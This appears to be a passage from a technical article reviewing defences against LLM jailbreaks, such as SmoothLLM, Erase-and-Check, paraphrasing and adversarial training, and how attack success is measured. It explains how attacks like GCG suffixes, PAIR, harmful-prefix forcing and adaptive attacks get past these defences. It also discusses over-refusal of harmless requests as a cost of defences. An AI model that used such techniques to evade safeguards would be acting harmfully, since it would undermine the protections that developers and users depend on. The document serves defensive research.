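# How input perturbation and adversarial training defend against jailbreak prompts, and why their results vary

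## Jailbreak prompts, the two defences and how success is measured

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a large language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write some of these prompts by hand and generate others with software. Two broad families of defence are input perturbation, which changes the prompt before the model answers it, and adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on attacks until it refuses them. Results for both vary a great deal, and a method that stops nearly every attack in one experiment may stop few in another. Some of that variation comes from differences in the attacks and models, but a fair amount comes from how researchers count successful attacks.

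### Refusal training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, some of it harmful. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. They usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with preference optimisation, which makes the answers that raters prefer more probable. This training teaches the model to refuse but does not remove what it would need to comply.

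In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal fails on some prompts. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction. The second, "mismatched generalisation", is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an encoding or format that no refusal example used. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, it stopped working on every prompt. This is decent evidence that competing objectives explain that attack's success, but as a general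 account the idea is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers a more mechanical explanation. The researchers compared models before and after safety training and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced the base version's answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%.

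So a refusal can depend on its opening words, and a harmful opening can likewise lead a model to comply. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models off with the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning grew longer. This is unsurprising given how the models are trained. Human writers don't naturally produce examples that start to comply and then refuse, and in preference optimisation the model rarely starts a harmful answer itself, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

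### Suffix attacks and semantic jailbreaks

A suffix attack appends a computed string to a harmful request. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by complying. GCG therefore targets the shallow spot just described.

A semantic jailbreak uses fluent language. PAIR automates this with a second language model, which repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's replies. Multi-turn attacks use earlier exchanges in a conversation to make the model more likely to answer a request it would have refused at the start.

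For a defender, these attacks differ in three ways.

- **Where the harmful content sits.** In a suffix attack the request usually stands in plain words, with the string after it. In a semantic jailbreak the request may be part of a story, a role or a professional pretext, or lie scattered across several messages, and there may be no separate piece to cut away.
- **How unusual the text looks.** GCG strings are mostly gibberish, which gives them high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple perplexity filter on five models, and at most 1% of the GCG prompts got past it. Fluent prompts give such a filter much less to catch.
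- **Whether small edits break it.** A computed string depends on particular tokens in a particular order. Jain and colleagues randomly split tokens into smaller pieces, and GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco-7B. On Falcon-7B it did not fall. A story with a few misspellings is still the same story, so one would expect semantic jailbreaks to survive this kind of edit far better, though that experiment did not include any.

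Some prompts blur this boundary. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that computes readable suffixes, which can evade perplexity filters. A request written in a cipher looks strange even though no optimisation produced it. Still, the distinction predicts a good deal about which defence will work.

### The two defences side by side

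Yi and colleagues sort defences by whether they modify the protected model, and the two families fall on opposite sides of that line.

| | Input perturbation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The prompt: characters, tokens or wording | The model's weights |
| Access the defender needs | Enough to send prompts and read answers | The weights, and the means to fine-tune them |
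| When the cost falls | With each request, as extra processing or extra model calls | Before deployment, as attack search and fine-tuning |
| What a new target model requires | The same wrapper, perhaps with new settings | Another round of fine-tuning |

Perturbation methods differ in how much computation they add to each answer. Splitting tokens differently adds little beyond the work of processing a longer input, and paraphrasing takes one call to another model. SmoothLLM, which randomly edits several copies of the prompt and decides by vote, needs an answer from the target model for each copy. Adversarial training adds almost no computation per answer once it is done. But Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that each model must be fine-tuned separately, which takes compute, expertise and good data. A company that can reach its model only through another company's interface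 generally cannot do this fine-tuning.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training came to language models from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Madry and colleagues gave the defence its best-known form there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes it as a loop: search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, train the model to behave correctly on them, repeat. Written for refusals, the loop aims at

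$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x')\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request from a dataset D, and y is the refusal the model should give. A(x) is the set of attacked versions of x that the defender chooses to consider. −log p is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The inner step therefore searches for the version of the request on which refusal is least likely, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make refusal likely even on that version.

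For images, the inner step takes little compute. Pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change them, and Jain and colleagues report that one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack. The set A(x) can also be defined naturally as all images within some small distance of the original. For text, the search takes far more compute because tokens are discrete. GCG as usually run takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one suffix of 20 tokens. A(x) is also harder to define, because a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request. The defender has to choose what A(x) contains, and the search returns only the worst input it happened to find. The formula doesn't guarantee protection against inputs outside A(x).

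Jain and colleagues avoided the computationally intensive search for attacks during training by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts written by people. GCG succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests against the resulting models, compared with 96% against the normally trained model. Their procedure is better described as additional refusal training. R2D2 runs the search during training, which requires more computation. Other methods reduce that computation with continuous attacks, which perturb the model's embeddings or internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) and need not correspond to any text.

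The formula also rewards refusal but includes no harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything solves it perfectly. Jain and colleagues note that fine-tuning only on harmful prompts quickly produces such a model. Developers therefore add ordinary instructions and train the model to keep answering them.

### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge decides produced the harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. If a tester sends one jailbreak prompt for each of 100 harmful requests and the judge marks 40 answers as harmful, the rate is 40%. If the judge marks only 10 with a defence in place, the rate falls to 10%, so the defence has removed three quarters of the successes.

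If a tester makes ten attempts per request, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Many papers count a request as broken once any attempt on it succeeds, so the same defence on the same model could be reported as having an attack success rate of 10% with one attempt per request or 65% with ten.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published work. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for GCG, but it selected the best of 392 answers per request for its own attack and used a single answer for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed about 98% of the time if given 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness turned up,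 to each of 160 unaltered requests from another study. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful without any jailbreak.

The choice of requests also affects the measured attack success rate. Those 160 requests were meant to violate providers' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answers to the acceptable requests raise a model's measured rate because they count as successful attacks, even though they break no policy.

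Then there are the judge's mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Take two models that attackers really break half the time. On one, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, and the measured rate is 60%. On the other the figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. One model looks 14 points safer, and the whole gap is judge error. Errors like these can also change which of several defences comes out ahead.

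The largest differences in results may come from whether the attacker adapts. A fixed attack uses a set of prompts or a standard search method that takes no account of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. PAIR reacts to the target model's replies, but its ordinary form is not adaptive in this sense because nobody has adjusted it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads for its user). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The team chose the attack it thought most promising for each defence and followed each paper's own test set-up where it could, so the results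 can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a defence with a low attack success rate against fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones.

Researchers differ on how much effort a test should allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues proposed capping the number of model evaluations, since searching for text attacks takes a lot of computation and a defence that multiplies that computation has some value. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Both approaches are reasonable. The first is suited to testing whether a defence slows down a casual attacker, and the second to testing whether it holds against a determined one.

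### What happens to harmless requests

An attack success rate means little without a measure of utility, which is how well the defended model still handles harmless requests. A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one that gives every prompt a bland, empty reply. Xu and colleagues warn that common metrics could rate the second model as robust. Researchers usually measure utility by running a standard benchmark with and without the defence and reporting the difference.

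Both kinds of defence can make a model less useful. In the token-splitting experiment, Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, dropped from 54.4% to 47.6%. With no attack present, the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered also rose, from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues tried a harsher variant of adversarial training that also pushed the model away from examples of harmful answers. The model ended up repeating the same token for almost every prompt, and they did not report its robustness.

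Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test because a benchmark of everyday instructions may contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how adding more safety feedback often makes models "overly safe", so that they refuse more and are less useful. Filters around a model can also flag harmless requests. The perplexity filter that caught practically every GCG prompt also flagged, on average, nearly one in ten ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. Jain and colleagues considered this rate untenable if the system simply dropped the flagged prompts.

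## Random edits and a majority vote: SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check

SmoothLLM, a wrapper that works with any model, is designed to disrupt the attack inside a suspicious prompt and still give an answer, whereas a perplexity filter rejects the prompt. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023, *SMOOTHLLM*) based it on the observation that changing a few characters of a GCG suffix often makes it useless.

### How SmoothLLM works

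The wrapper treats every prompt the same way, whether or not it contains an attack.

1. It makes N copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. In each copy it edits a share q of the characters, chosen at random. An insert edit adds a random character after each chosen one, a swap edit replaces each chosen character, and a patch edit replaces one unbroken run of characters.
3. The target model answers every copy.
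4. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not. If more than half are jailbroken, the vote is "jailbroken". Otherwise it is "safe".
5. The wrapper returns one answer, picked at random from those that agree with the vote.

The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because SmoothLLM doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it starts. If most of the answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer. It doesn't generate refusals itself and relies on the model to refuse most of the edited copies.

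The judge matters more here than in most defences because its verdicts are the votes. For GCG attacks, Robey and colleagues used a list of stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as jailbroken. Harmless prompts still get answers under this rule because most of their copies produce ordinary replies, which also count as jailbroken, and the vote returns one of those. The paper's definitions use the same judge to score the final answer. If the judge misclassifies a harmful answer as a refusal, the error affects both the vote and the score, so the reported attack success rate can't reveal it.

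### How fragile the suffixes are

Robey and colleagues ran the GCG attack on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98% of them against Vicuna-13B and 51% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then edited a percentage (q) of the characters in each suffix, from 5% to 20%. According to the paper's text, insert and patch edits at q = 10% brought the success rate below 1%, but according to the chart's caption, swap edits achieved this result.

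Neither version fits well with another experiment in the paper, which ran SmoothLLM with only two copies at q = 10%. GCG still succeeded on Vicuna 13.9% of the time with swap edits, 19.1% with insert edits and 39.8% with patch edits. On Llama 2 the rates were between 2.8% and 11%. With two copies, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if both are jailbroken, so the rate for a single edited copy must be at least as high. This experiment edited the whole prompt and not just the suffix, but at the same density, and some of the counted successes may have been confused answers. Even so, "below 1%" looks too strong for one round of edits. The figure is better supported for the vote, since the success rate fell below 1% on both models with swap edits and more than six copies.

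With four or fewer copies, heavier editing sometimes raised the measured attack success rate. At q = 20%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

### k-instability and the success formula

To calculate how many copies and edits are enough, Robey and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the suffix is k-unstable for a given model, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works if fewer do.

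Let α be the probability that one randomly edited copy does not jailbreak the model. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the wrapper makes M swap edits, where M is qm rounded down. Replacement characters come from an alphabet of v characters, so each has a probability p = 1 − 1/v of differing from the one it replaces. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}\;\sum_{c=k}^{i}\binom{i}{c}\,p^{c}(1-p)^{i-c}$$

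The fraction is the probability that exactly i of the M edits land in the suffix. The inner sum is the probability that at least k of those i characters really change. (The paper prints M in place of m_S in the first binomial coefficient, and Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, repeat the slip. Taken literally, the printed version would make α tiny even for very fragile suffixes.)

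The defence succeeds if no more than half of the N copies jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so if j is the number that do, the defence success probability (DSP) is

$$\text{DSP}=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

If half of a 200-character prompt is suffix, SmoothLLM with q = 10% and an alphabet of 100 characters makes 20 edits per copy. On average, ten of those edits land in the suffix.

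| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | α, for one copy | Defence success with N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.999 | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.745 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.226 | 5% |
| 21 or more | 0 | 0% |

The drop between k = 9 and k = 12 is steep because the average number of edits in the suffix falls between those values. Above k = 20, no copy can contain enough changes, however many copies the wrapper makes.

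Robey and colleagues call the formula a certificate, but it holds only for suffixes that meet the assumption. They calculated success probabilities for k = 2, 5 and 8 without measuring k for individual suffixes, and a defender can't determine k from an incoming prompt. A sharp threshold also describes real suffixes only roughly, since a suffix might fail when one important character changes but still work after ten changes elsewhere.

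### What the vote does to α

The second formula applies to any prompt for which α is known, regardless of why the copies succeed or fail. If α is 0.8, a single edited copy is safe 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies raises this to about 99.4%. If α is 0.3, the vote lowers the chance of a safe result from 30% to about 15%. With ten copies, the vote helps when α is above a threshold slightly higher than 0.4 and hurts when it is below. The threshold is under 0.5 because a tie counts as safe.

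This means that SmoothLLM can make a prompt more dangerous. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from the undefended model 70% of the time and random typos don't affect it, it would get one 85% of the time against SmoothLLM with ten copies, and about 95% with 20. SmoothLLM can only lower the success rate of a k-unstable suffix, because by definition the unedited suffix always works. The risk comes from prompts that work some of the time and don't depend on exact characters. Pratap and colleagues point out that semantic jailbreaks can survive more edits than SmoothLLM makes, in which case α falls towards zero.

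### Results by attack and model

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with simpler defences on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of harmful requests, using ten copies and q = 5%. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
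| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM does no better against GCG than the perplexity filter, which needs no extra answers from the target model. Even deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary cut GCG's average success rate across the four models from about 24% to 4%.

The defences differ more against PAIR. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the perplexity filter cut it to 36%. On Vicuna, PAIR still succeeded nearly half the time against SmoothLLM. PAIR's prompts are fluent, and the theory of k-unstable suffixes doesn't explain why random typos would stop them. The typos may make the model worse at following elaborate instructions in general, including the attacker's.

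The paper's text also reports a 29-fold reduction in PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5, whereas the table shows a roughly sixfold one, from 76% to 12%. The figures may differ because the headline chart gives the best result from a range of settings for N and q. Those settings were chosen after seeing how each attack fared, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

In the same chart, two other suffix attacks have near-zero success. RandomSearch improves a suffix by trying random changes, and AmpleGCG uses a model trained to generate suffixes. The 2023 preprint called SmoothLLM the state of the art against all four attacks. The journal version, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025), claims only "improved robustness", which describes the PAIR results more fairly.

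### Attacks that know about the wrapper

GCG needs gradients, but it can't get a usable one through random edits and a vote. Robey and colleagues therefore tried to attack an approximation. They first searched for a suffix that works on average over many edited copies. This failed within a few steps because changing characters changes how the text splits into tokens, so the gradients for different copies have different sizes and can't be added together. They then edited tokens instead of characters, which keeps the sizes equal. They ran GCG against this version and used the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. The suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

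This is useful evidence against one kind of adaptive attack, but it covers little of what an informed attacker could do. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, an attack that needs no gradients. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded 69% of the time without a defence and 55% with SmoothLLM. When PAIR could react to the defended model, its success rate rose to 63%, which reversed more than half of SmoothLLM's reduction.

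A closely related wrapper, RA-LLM, randomly drops parts of the input where SmoothLLM scrambles characters. It uses the shortened versions only to decide whether the input is harmful. If the input seems harmless, RA-LLM returns the underlying model's answer to the original text, so ordinary users don't get an answer to a damaged prompt. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) reports success rates of 3% to 11% for adaptive attacks. Random dropping blocks gradients just as random edits do, and an attacker's prompt has to survive the dropping and still work when the model reads it whole. The attacks behind those figures ran into the same gradient problem, so the figures are weaker evidence about attackers who rewrite prompts in plain language.

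### What the edits cost harmless prompts

Random edits also make models less accurate on harmless prompts. With patch edits, q = 5% and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Llama 2 did worse with swap edits, scoring 55.1% with two copies at the same q. Guessing would score about 50%, because each PIQA question has two choices.

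On another test, OpenBookQA, swap edits at q = 5% lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to about 25%, which is what guessing would produce on its four-option questions. At q = 2% the score stayed above 31%. Robey and colleagues describe the losses on this test as small, which they are in absolute terms. Lowering q protects utility, but it also reduces the number of edits that reach a suffix, and therefore the largest k that the wrapper can handle.

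The paper offers a variant meant to avoid this trade-off. It raises the voting threshold from one half to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is "jailbroken" only if every copy is jailbroken. According to the text, the wrapper then answers the original, unedited prompt whenever the vote is "safe". That rule can't be right as written, because a typical GCG prompt fails on at least one edited copy, so the vote would be "safe" and the model would receive the intact attack. Yet the paper reports GCG success rates of 0% to 2% for the variant, and the same performance on harmless instructions as the undefended model. The description probably has the condition reversed. Both results make sense if the wrapper answers the original prompt only when the model refuses none of the edited copies.

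### Erase-and-Check

Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains for a harmful request, using a separate filter. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues designed it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile an adversarial suffix is.

In its basic form, Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to d deleted tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and d is 20. The last deletion removes exactly the suffix, so the system rejects the prompt if the filter would have flagged the request on its own, whatever the suffix contained.

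The theorem puts this in terms of averages. For harmful requests P drawn from a set H, and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\text{is-harmful}(P)\big]$$

where each function equals 1 when it flags its input and 0 otherwise. The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. Nobody has to run an attack to find that number. Kumar and colleagues measured it for two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 requests in a test set after the team had fine-tuned it on others from the same list.

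The 100% figure warrants some caution because the test requests may closely resemble the training ones. Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests in AdvBench that ask for bomb-making instructions in almost the same words. The theorem carries a filter's accuracy on plain requests over to attacked ones, but it can't make the filter accurate on kinds of requests that the filter handles badly.

#### Why the suffix must be short and in one piece

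The guarantee holds only if one of the deletions restores the original request. With a limit of 20 tokens, it doesn't cover a 21-token suffix. It also doesn't cover text inserted in the middle of the request, because deleting from the end can't remove that text without also removing the part of the request that follows it. Kumar and colleagues handle insertions by deleting from more places, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20, the basic form runs the filter 21 times. Allowing for one inserted block anywhere takes up to about 2,000 checks, and allowing for two takes up to about 4 million.

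The most general form of Erase-and-Check allows for extra tokens scattered through the prompt, so it has to try erasing every possible set of them. For six scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt, that means checking more than a billion versions. On the team's own test prompts, the DistilBERT implementation averaged 28 seconds per prompt for six tokens, compared with about a third of a second for two.

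All these forms assume that the attacker only adds text. If the attacker rewords the request, as semantic jailbreaks usually do, deleting text cannot recover the original, and the guarantee does not apply.

#### Any flag is enough

Erase-and-Check rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, rather than taking a majority vote. One of the versions checked is the original prompt, so the procedure always catches at least as many attacks as the filter would alone, a guarantee that SmoothLLM lacks.

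Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap heavily, because the checked versions of a prompt are so similar. On harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, both filters were right at least 97% of the time with deletions of up to 30 tokens from the end. When the procedure also deleted blocks from the middle, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and the team stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT stayed above 98%, probably because its training had included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe.

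Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions of Erase-and-Check that carry no guarantee, using GCG suffixes optimised to fool the DistilBERT filter. Without any deletions, 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past the filter. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of these requests. A sample that small will usually miss the one version that contains only the original request, so the filter must also recognise requests with part of the suffix still attached or a little of the request missing. This fits the idea that these suffixes are fragile, though the attacker had optimised them against the filter and not the deletions.

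#### Both wrappers in a later test

Lin and colleagues tested both wrappers as baselines for their own defence, so they had less reason than the wrappers' inventors to find the best settings. The first five columns show attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, and the last two show scores on tests of harmless instructions, all in per cent. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. AutoDAN-Turbo uses a language model to build a collection of persuasive strategies.

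| Defence | GCG | PAIR | RandomSearch | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 69 | 89 | 95 | 75 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 4 | 55 | 68 | 55 | 52 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| Erase-and-Check | 17 | 6 | 24 | 21 | 37 | 49.0 | 26.3 |

SmoothLLM again stops GCG, but RandomSearch still succeeds 68% of the time, though Robey and colleagues had reduced its success rate to almost zero. On Llama 2 in the same test, RandomSearch's success rate fell from 90% to zero. SmoothLLM also reduces utility far more than it did in the original paper.

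Erase-and-Check does surprisingly well against attacks outside its guarantee, especially PAIR. This is probably because it runs the filter on many shortened versions of a fluent attack and needs to flag only one. Flagging prompts this readily would also explain why the IFEval score drops by nearly half. If so, the PAIR results come more from the filter's tendency to flag prompts than from the guarantee.

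### Are all successful jailbreaks fragile?

SmoothLLM's certificate applies only to fragile suffixes, but Lin and colleagues claim that successful jailbreaks of every kind are fragile. Their evidence is that GCG, PAIR and similar methods all go through many rounds of failed attempts, which suggests that working prompts are rare and scattered among prompts that fail. Almost any small change should then turn a working jailbreak into a failed one, which the model refuses. A harmless prompt has no refused prompts nearby, so the model should still answer it after the same kind of change.

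The researchers tested this by adding noise to embeddings, mostly that of the prompt's last token. They tried about 1,200 noise strengths per prompt, and at least one always made the model refuse a jailbreak, for all five automated attacks tested. The same search never produced a refusal on harmless prompts. Their detector, built on this search, looks for such noise more efficiently, within a fixed budget, and rejects a prompt if it finds noise that triggers a refusal. On three open models, it caught at least 87% of the jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch and I-FSJ and wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions.

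PAIR's prompts are fluent, so this is evidence that fragility extends beyond gibberish. But SmoothLLM needs a stronger kind of fragility. The noise strengths that caused refusals were scattered among strengths that changed nothing, and the researchers needed a search algorithm to find them. They showed that each jailbreak has at least one nearby variant that the model refuses. A majority vote over random edits works only if the model refuses about half or more of the nearby variants. A jailbreak could easily have some refused variants but too few for the vote to work, and SmoothLLM's weak results on PAIR in the same paper suggest that this is true of many.

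Long searches also don't necessarily mean that successes are rare. A search can take many rounds because it starts in a bad place or moves inefficiently, and still end in a wide region where most variations work. Handwritten role-play prompts that people reuse with different requests seem to fall in such regions. The five attacks in the experiments were all automated, and none was a conversation over several turns. The detector was weakest against AutoDAN-Turbo, catching only 52% to 68% of its prompts, which rely on varied persuasive strategies.

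To support the claim for semantic jailbreaks, researchers would have to collect handwritten and multi-turn prompts that work, make random changes of a fixed size without searching for favourable ones, and report how often the jailbreak fails. That share would be α in the voting formula. They would also need to test harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a worried parent's questions about poisons, because the false-alarm tests used everyday instructions, which a model is unlikely to refuse after a small change. If a little noise also makes the model refuse the parent, the detector is responding to the subject of the prompt rather than the jailbreak.

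## Rewriting the prompt while keeping its meaning

Random typos make harmless prompts harder to read and fail to stop many fluent jailbreaks. A defender can instead have a language model reword the prompt, hoping to remove the attack while keeping the request. Jain and colleagues tested the simplest version, a single paraphrase, in 2023.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

The team had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave the target model only the paraphrase. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests each model answered.

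| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

With paraphrasing, each model behaved much as it does without an attack. ChatGPT usually dropped the suffix, so the target model received something close to the plain harmful request. Vicuna refuses nearly all such requests, while Alpaca answers nearly all of them. Paraphrasing removes the attack, but the target model still has to refuse the request. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

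Paraphrasing harmless AlpacaEval instructions lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of this loss may be avoidable, because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Given the answer as its prompt, Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts that teach a task through examples.

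To get a suffix past a paraphraser, an attacker has to make the paraphraser reproduce it. Jain and colleagues showed that this is possible when the attacker has the paraphraser's weights. They used GCG to find an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. The demonstration covers only one string and one model, and they expected the attack to be harder against a paraphraser whose weights are secret.

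Retokenisation, the token-splitting defence from the first section, changes the prompt much less, because every character stays in place. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging short pieces of text into longer ones. The defence skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, GCG still succeeded on about half of the requests against Vicuna and Guanaco, and Guanaco's AlpacaEval score fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. Paraphrasing worked better on Vicuna, cutting GCG's success rate to 5% with a broadly similar loss in performance.

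Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on retokenisation that used a string of single characters separated by spaces, which the defence cannot split further. It succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna with the defence and 7% without it. Because the attack rarely worked even on the undefended model, we can learn little about the defence from these results.

### What a paraphrase keeps

Take an invented, harmless prompt:

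> You are a retired baker in a short story who never turns a question away. In exactly three sentences, all in lower case, tell your apprentice how to keep a sourdough starter alive. tulip)) ;;vor kettle==

A paraphrase might read:

> Write as an old baker who answers every question, and briefly explain to an apprentice how to maintain a sourdough starter.

Rewriting removed the nonsense at the end of the prompt, and would have removed a suffix attack too. It also removed the three-sentence limit and the lower case, both of which the user wanted. It kept the baker who answers every question because he is part of what the prompt means, but in a semantic jailbreak a character like him could be the attack.

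A more faithful paraphrase would have kept the formatting, but also the baker role-play. A looser one might have asked only how to maintain a sourdough starter, which would remove the role-play but fail anyone who wanted a story. Every method in this section faces this conflict because it has to remove the attack and keep the request, and in a semantic jailbreak both are part of the prompt's meaning. To separate them, the system has to determine which parts of the prompt matter to the request and which are there to get it answered.

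### SemanticSmooth

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) keeps SmoothLLM's copies and majority vote but replaces the typos with seven kinds of rewriting. The target model does the rewriting, so this step needs no second model, and the randomness in the model's output makes the copies differ. The table shows the results for each kind of rewriting used alone on Vicuna-13B. The GCG and PAIR columns are attack success rates, and all figures are percentages.

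| Rewrite | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 86.9 |
| Correct spelling and grammar | 16.7 | 56.7 | 81.9 |
| Put verbs in the past tense | 23.3 | 53.3 | 79.9 |
| Replace verbs and nouns with synonyms | 12.0 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| Translate into French | 10.7 | 49.3 | 65.7 |
| Paraphrase | 15.3 | 44.0 | 76.0 |
| Reformat in markdown | 6.7 | 31.3 | 60.1 |
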